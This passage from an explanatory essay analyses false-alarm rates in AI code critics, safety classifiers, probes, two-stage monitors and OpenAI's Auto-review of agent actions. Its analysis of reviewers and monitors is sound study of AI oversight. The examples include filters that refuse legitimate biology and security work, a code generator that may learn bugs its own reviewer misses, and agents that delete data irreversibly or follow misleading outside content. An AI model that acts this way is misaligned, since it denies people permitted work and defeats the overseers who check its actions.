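This also affects OpenAI's comparison between Codex's code and human code. The same underlying model writes and reviews Codex's code, so OpenAI watches for signs that the generator has learned to get around its own reviewer. It considers the edit rates, 46% for Codex's code and 53% for human code, similar enough to be reassuring, while acknowledging that the two sets of changes differ. But if 60% of comments were right in both sets and authors acted on 20% of wrong ones, the gap could arise just because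 authors acted on 63% of right comments on Codex's code and 75% on human code. And if Codex had learned to write bugs that the reviewer can't see, the reviewer wouldn't comment on them and the edit rate wouldn't change.

Using edits as a training reward would be even riskier, because the critic could earn reward by reporting trivial things that are easy to change. Running tests before and after an edit, as in the fix-based filter for code reviewers, would catch some needless or harmful edits. For the rest, a developer can have experts judge a random sample of comments, including ignored ones, without telling the experts how the code's author responded. The experts should record separately whether each comment was right and whether it was worth reading.

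A developer could estimate how much the findings help by withholding a random share of the less serious ones and comparing how often the affected code later needs a repair. OpenAI says that fewer merged changes now need follow-up bug fixes, which measures the benefit more directly than the edit rate does. But without a comparison group, the decline could also be due to better code from the generator.

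## Safety classifiers and monitors when violations are rare

Flaws are often common in the difficult proofs and long programs that critics check, but the dangerous requests and actions that safety classifiers look for in an AI system's traffic are usually very rare. Developers train these classifiers on many harmful examples, because a classifier can't learn to recognise harm from very few, and then run them on traffic that is almost all harmless. If half the training examples are harmful but only one conversation in 10,000 is harmful in use, a conversation that the classifier scores as 99% likely to be harmful has only about a 1% chance of being harmful after correcting for the base rate.

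Security engineers met this problem decades ago in programs that search computer logs for break-ins. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered a small network with 100,000 logged events a day, two of them intrusions. If a detector caught both and raised a false alarm on one harmless event in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms would be right. If it raised false alarms on one in 1,000, it would produce about 100 a day, and only 2% of its alarms would be right. The hit rate matters much less, since lowering it from 100% to 70% for the first detector would reduce the share of correct alarms only from 66% to 58%. Axelsson expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers would log more harmless activity while intrusions probably wouldn't increase as quickly.

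### One day of alarms

Suppose an AI service handles a million conversations a day, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier gives every conversation a suspicion score. The scores of harmless and harmful conversations follow bell curves of equal width, with averages four standard deviations apart, which is a very good separation. A reviewer needs five minutes to check each alarm.

| False-alarm rate | Harmful conversations caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right | Reviewer hours |
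|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 841 |
| 0.1% | 82 | 1,000 | 8% | 90 |
| 0.01% | 61 | 100 | 38% | 13 |
| 0.001% | 40 | 10 | 80% | 4 |

At the most sensitive setting, the service would need about 105 people working eight-hour days. Raising the false-alarm rate from 0.01% to 0.1% catches 21 more harmful conversations and takes nearly four extra reviewer hours for each one. Raising it again to 1% catches only 13 more and takes about 56 extra hours for each.

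### Choosing the false-alarm rate first

Almost any classifier can score well on harmful test cases if nobody counts its false alarms. Developers therefore often first choose a false-alarm rate they can tolerate. They run the classifier on real harmless traffic and set the threshold so that it flags harmless traffic at that rate. Then they measure what share of a separate set of harmful examples the classifier catches at that threshold.

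Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, used a version of this method for Anthropic classifiers that block help with chemical weapons. They tried many combinations of thresholds and, among those that met three limits on refusals, kept the one with the highest hit rate. On WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, the classifiers could add at most half a percentage point to the refusal rate in longer conversations and could wrongly refuse at most 5% of single questions. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that sound harmful, they could add at most five percentage points to the refusal rate.

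A threshold set on one source of traffic can produce a different refusal rate on another. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set two systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, and the systems refused 0.073% and 0.038% of Anthropic's own traffic. Estimating very low rates also requires large samples. With 10,000 harmless conversations, a threshold set to flag 0.1% depends on the ten highest scores, and the actual false alarm rate could easily be between 0.05% and 0.18%.

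It also matters whether the rate is per message or per session. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of messages and its errors are independent, it will interrupt about 10% of sessions that last 200 messages.

An average false-alarm rate can hide a much higher rate for some users. If chemistry questions make up 1% of traffic and attract all the false alarms, an overall rate of 0.05% means that the classifier blocks 5% of harmless chemistry questions. Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) tests for this kind of problem by measuring false alarms separately on a set for general "overtriggering" and on "hard negatives", harmless cases that are easy to mistake for harmful ones.

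### Two-stage monitoring

Running a capable classifier on every message takes a lot of compute. A developer can instead run a check that needs less compute on everything and send only suspicious cases to the more capable classifier. If an alarm requires both checks to flag a conversation, the combined hit rate is the product of their hit rates, and the combined false-alarm rate is the product of their false-alarm rates, as when a second model checks a critic's objections. This calculation must use the second check's rates on the cases it receives, which match its rates on all traffic only if the two checks make independent errors.

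Suppose the check that uses less compute has a hit rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and the one that uses more has rates of 90% and 1%. If their errors are independent, both checks flag 89% of violations and 0.05% of harmless conversations. But classifiers often flag the same harmless conversations. The next table shows the effect of different amounts of overlap for the service with a million conversations a day.

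| Overlap between false alarms | Combined false-alarm rate | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors are independent | 0.05% | 500 | 15% |
| Costly check flags 5% of the harmless cases it receives | 0.25% | 2,500 | 3% |
| Cheap check also flags everything the costly check flags | 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% |

The hit rate ranges only from 89%, if the checks miss different harmful conversations, to 90%, if they miss the same ones.

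Results from Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the first check in a two-stage system can flag nearly all the harmless traffic that the second check would wrongly refuse. One of their classifiers, working alone, refused 0.038% of Anthropic's traffic. A two-stage system refused 0.036%, although its first check, which used less computation, passed only about 10% of traffic to a second check similar to that classifier. If the two checks' errors had been independent, the rate would have been about 0.004%. The comparison is rough, because the two systems used different underlying models and some refusals may have been correct. Still, the first check seems to have saved a lot of computation but removed very few false alarms.

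Their final system first checks traffic with a probe, a simple classifier that uses the numbers the protected model already computes while writing its answer. The probe therefore needs almost no extra compute. It passed on about 5.5% of traffic, and the system refused 0.05%, so fewer than one in a hundred of the cases passed on ended in a refusal. For each case passed on, the system averages the scores of the probe and the classifier that needs more compute, with slightly more weight on the probe. The two scores were less correlated than those of two ordinary classifiers, but the researchers measured this on misuse attempts, and false alarms on harmless traffic could still overlap. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other classifiers did.

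The Gemini paper describes another arrangement, with two thresholds on the probe's score. The probe alone decides cases above the upper threshold or below the lower one, and a language model examines the rest. This saves computation on obvious violations too, but the language model can't correct a false alarm that scores above the upper threshold.

### How Anthropic reduced needless refusals

Constitutional Classifiers are named after a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model uses these rules to generate training examples, which are then translated and rephrased to add variety. The researchers also add ordinary harmless requests. The refusal rate has fallen, according to Anthropic's published figures.

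| System | Refusals on Anthropic's traffic |
|---|---|
| Early prototype | About 44% |
| Improved version with the prototype's rules | About 1.74% |
| Chemical-weapons version, 2025 | 0.38 points more than without classifiers |
| Older design in the 2026 comparison | 0.073% |
| Final system, 2026 | 0.050% |

Sharma and colleagues had put resistance to misuse first, so the prototype was too strict for normal use. To reduce its false alarms, they greatly expanded the list of permitted content, which included topics such as common medications, household chemicals and high-school chemistry. The classifier could then learn from harmless examples close to the boundary, as well as from obviously unrelated ones. They also reset the thresholds and added more varied training data. Because they made these changes together, it isn't clear how much each contributed to the fall from 44% to 1.74%, but they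 describe specifying permitted content as essential for limiting needless refusals.

The 0.38-point increase comes from 5,000 randomly chosen conversations, so it is a net 19 extra refusals. The true increase could plausibly be between about 0.2 and 0.6 points. Anthropic later described it as an increase in refusals of harmless queries, which is probably almost right, although a random sample can include a few harmful queries. The increase was more noticeable for chemistry questions.

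The older design reached a rate of 0.073% in the newer comparison, so most of the drop from 0.38% to the 2026 system's 0.05% probably came from different thresholds, training or traffic rather than from the new design. The new design's clearer advantages were that it resisted misuse better at a similar refusal rate and used about 96% less compute than the older design.

The classifier checks an answer repeatedly while the model is writing it, and a single alarm stops the answer. If each of 500 checks independently had a 0.001% chance of a false alarm, about 0.5% of harmless answers would be stopped. To reduce false alarms, Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's scores over 16 consecutive tokens (words or parts of words) during training, so that one odd word has less influence. They also penalise confident alarms on harmless text especially heavily. They suggest that training data closer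 to real traffic could reduce false alarms further.

### Filters that block legitimate work

Specialised fields have had serious problems despite low average refusal rates. *BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on screening biological designs, tested how often three Claude models refused to assess biological sequences.

| Model | Toxin sequences refused | Harmless sequences refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
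| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

If one sequence in 1,000 were a toxin, about 1.1% of Opus's refusals and 0.2% of Sonnet's would be for toxins. Haiku avoided needless refusals only because it refused almost nothing. According to the paper, a refusal does not prove that a model has recognised a hazard, since the model may be refusing anything on the subject.

Anthropic deliberately accepted many false alarms when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It reported that its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the cybersecurity classifiers block so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. At the end of June, it added another classifier, which flagged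 harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

The filters also interfered with independent testing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when its safeguards affected the results. Diverting requests to another model, Opus 4.8, did less damage on Agents' Last Exam, a test of AI agents. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, and 17.6% of the diverted tasks succeeded. The overall pass rate was 22.0%, which implies that the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks.

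For the August update to the biology filter, Anthropic rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. The filter still diverts much professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design, because the same knowledge can help someone make a weapon. Whether these blocks are false alarms depends on how a violation is defined. Anthropic considers them correct under a broad rule, even when a vaccine researcher loses access.

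Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* still warns security professionals to expect frequent diversions and advises against using the model for professional biology. The checks also cover files and search results the model reads, so text the user never wrote can trigger a block. Users may have to pay for refused requests in some categories, including biology. Anthropic says it charges for them to disrupt coordinated attempts to defeat its safeguards, and that these categories had its lowest false-alarm rates as of September.

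### OpenAI's Auto-review

A monitor of agents' actions can make false alarms less disruptive by helping the agent continue. OpenAI's Codex normally works in a "sandbox", a restricted environment where it can edit certain files and run commands. It needs permission for actions outside the sandbox, such as most network requests. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that gives or refuses this permission in place of the user.

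In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Without the reviewer, all 720 actions would have interrupted someone. The reviewer gives a reason for each denial, and repeated denials stop the agent. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a user can override a denial, but only for a single retry of that exact action.

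The reviewer approved 99.1% of requests in a larger sample of internal traffic. On synthetic dangerous cases, it denied 90.3% of actions in which the agent went too far on its own, such as deleting data irreversibly. It caught 99.3% of cases in which outside content had misled the agent in one of three serious ways, and 90.2% when the test covered more categories. Many of the additional misses were arguably not serious. On a separate set of difficult cases, its hit rate was 96.1%.

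A 99.1% approval rate shows that the reviewer is unobtrusive, but a reviewer that approved everything would have a rate of 100%. The share of the actual reviewer's denials that are correct depends on how often requests are dangerous. The next table assumes that it denies 0.9% of requests and catches 90% of dangerous ones.

| Requests that are dangerous | Share of denials that are right | Dangerous actions approved per 10,000 requests |
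|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 1 |
| 0.5% | 50% | 5 |
| 1% | 100% | 10 |

The approval rate could therefore be the same whether nearly all denials were mistaken or nearly all were right. OpenAI compared the reviewer's decisions with requests that users had approved. If those users were always right, every denial was a false alarm, but Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that people sometimes approve commands they don't understand. Independent experts would have to check the denials and a random sample of approvals to settle the question.

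The 99.93% figure for all actions is even less informative about the reviewer's judgement, because it includes the actions in the sandbox that the reviewer never saw. Codex's success in finding other routes after denials means that a mistaken denial need not stop the work, but it doesn't prove that the original actions were dangerous.

### The people who read the alarms

Many monitors send their alarms to people, who are also affected by low base rates. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found in 2005 that people searching images for a target miss it much more often when it rarely appears. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% or fewer of the images. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the effect in radiologists and airport security officers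 too. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) notes that targets appear in far fewer than 1% of cases in cancer screening and airport baggage checks.

People seem to miss rare targets partly because their attention wanders. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared either 10% or 50% of the time, and attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. In an earlier series of seven experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, having people work in pairs or slowing their responses did not help. Detection improved only when the experimenters added short periods with frequent targets and feedback, which also increased false alarms.

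Reviewers see only the conversations a classifier flags, so the prevalence of harmful conversations in what they read equals the classifier's precision. In the daily example, the most sensitive setting flags 95 harmful conversations along with 9,999 false alarms. If reviewers miss 40% of the harmful ones, they catch 57. At a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, the classifier flags 61 harmful conversations, and 38% of its alarms are correct. If reviewers miss only 10% of those 61, they catch 55, almost as many, in about a sixtieth of the reviewing time. These miss rates are assumptions, since the experiments used images rather than conversations, but they show how extra alarms can produce almost no extra detections.

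Reviewers may also stop taking alarms seriously. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, but studies of power stations and factories suggested to him that most operators would lose faith in a system long before half its alarms were false. UT Austin's lecture *Intrusion Detection* warns that people may ignore or disable a system that raises frequent false alarms. Some scepticism is reasonable when only 1% of alarms are right, but dismissing them unread can be a mistake if a missed violation would be very harmful. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* sensibly treats a flag as a reason to review an agent's actions, not as proof that anything went wrong.

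### When a high false-alarm rate is still right

False alarms matter even when a missed violation could be catastrophic. If no number of them mattered, even the smallest chance of harm would justify a block. No suspicion score in the daily example rules out harm completely, so the service would have to block every conversation. If a missed violation is instead a million times as harmful as a needless block, then under the earlier cost rule the service should block anything with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of harm. It would then block about a fifth of all conversations in the example, including nearly 200,000 harmless ones a day, to catch practically all of the 100 harmful ones.

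The argument also leaves out how people respond to false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues report that frustrated users switch Codex to a mode without the sandbox. Others write broad exceptions, and a sizeable minority inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with the word "python". Suppose one monitor catches 95% of violations when it is on, but 40% of users turn it off. Another has fewer false alarms and catches 82% when it is on, and only 5% of users turn it off. If violations are spread evenly among users, the first monitor catches 57% of all violations and the second catches 78%.

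That objection is weaker for Fable 5 because users can't turn off its classifiers. Blocking can still push people toward less protected models, and it delays medical research and defensive security work. The calculation should include these drawbacks even when the harm that blocking could prevent is much larger.

A high false-alarm rate makes the most sense when a miss could be catastrophic and a false alarm does little harm. In a two-stage system, the first check uses little compute and can flag 5% or 10% of traffic, because a flag usually only triggers a second check. Diverting a health question to a slightly weaker model also does much less harm than refusing to answer it. A high false-alarm rate is even easier to justify if the broad filter is temporary. Anthropic argued that waiting for a more precise biology filter would have delayed Fable 5 for everyone by weeks or months, and it narrowed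 the filter about two months after launch.

That argument is much less convincing for a professional biologist, whose work the filter still largely blocks. A developer can also manage the risk by pausing releases. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models on 30 November 2026 so that its safeguards could catch up. A pause avoids both missed violations and false alarms on the new model, but it also withholds the model from everyone whose requests would have been harmless.
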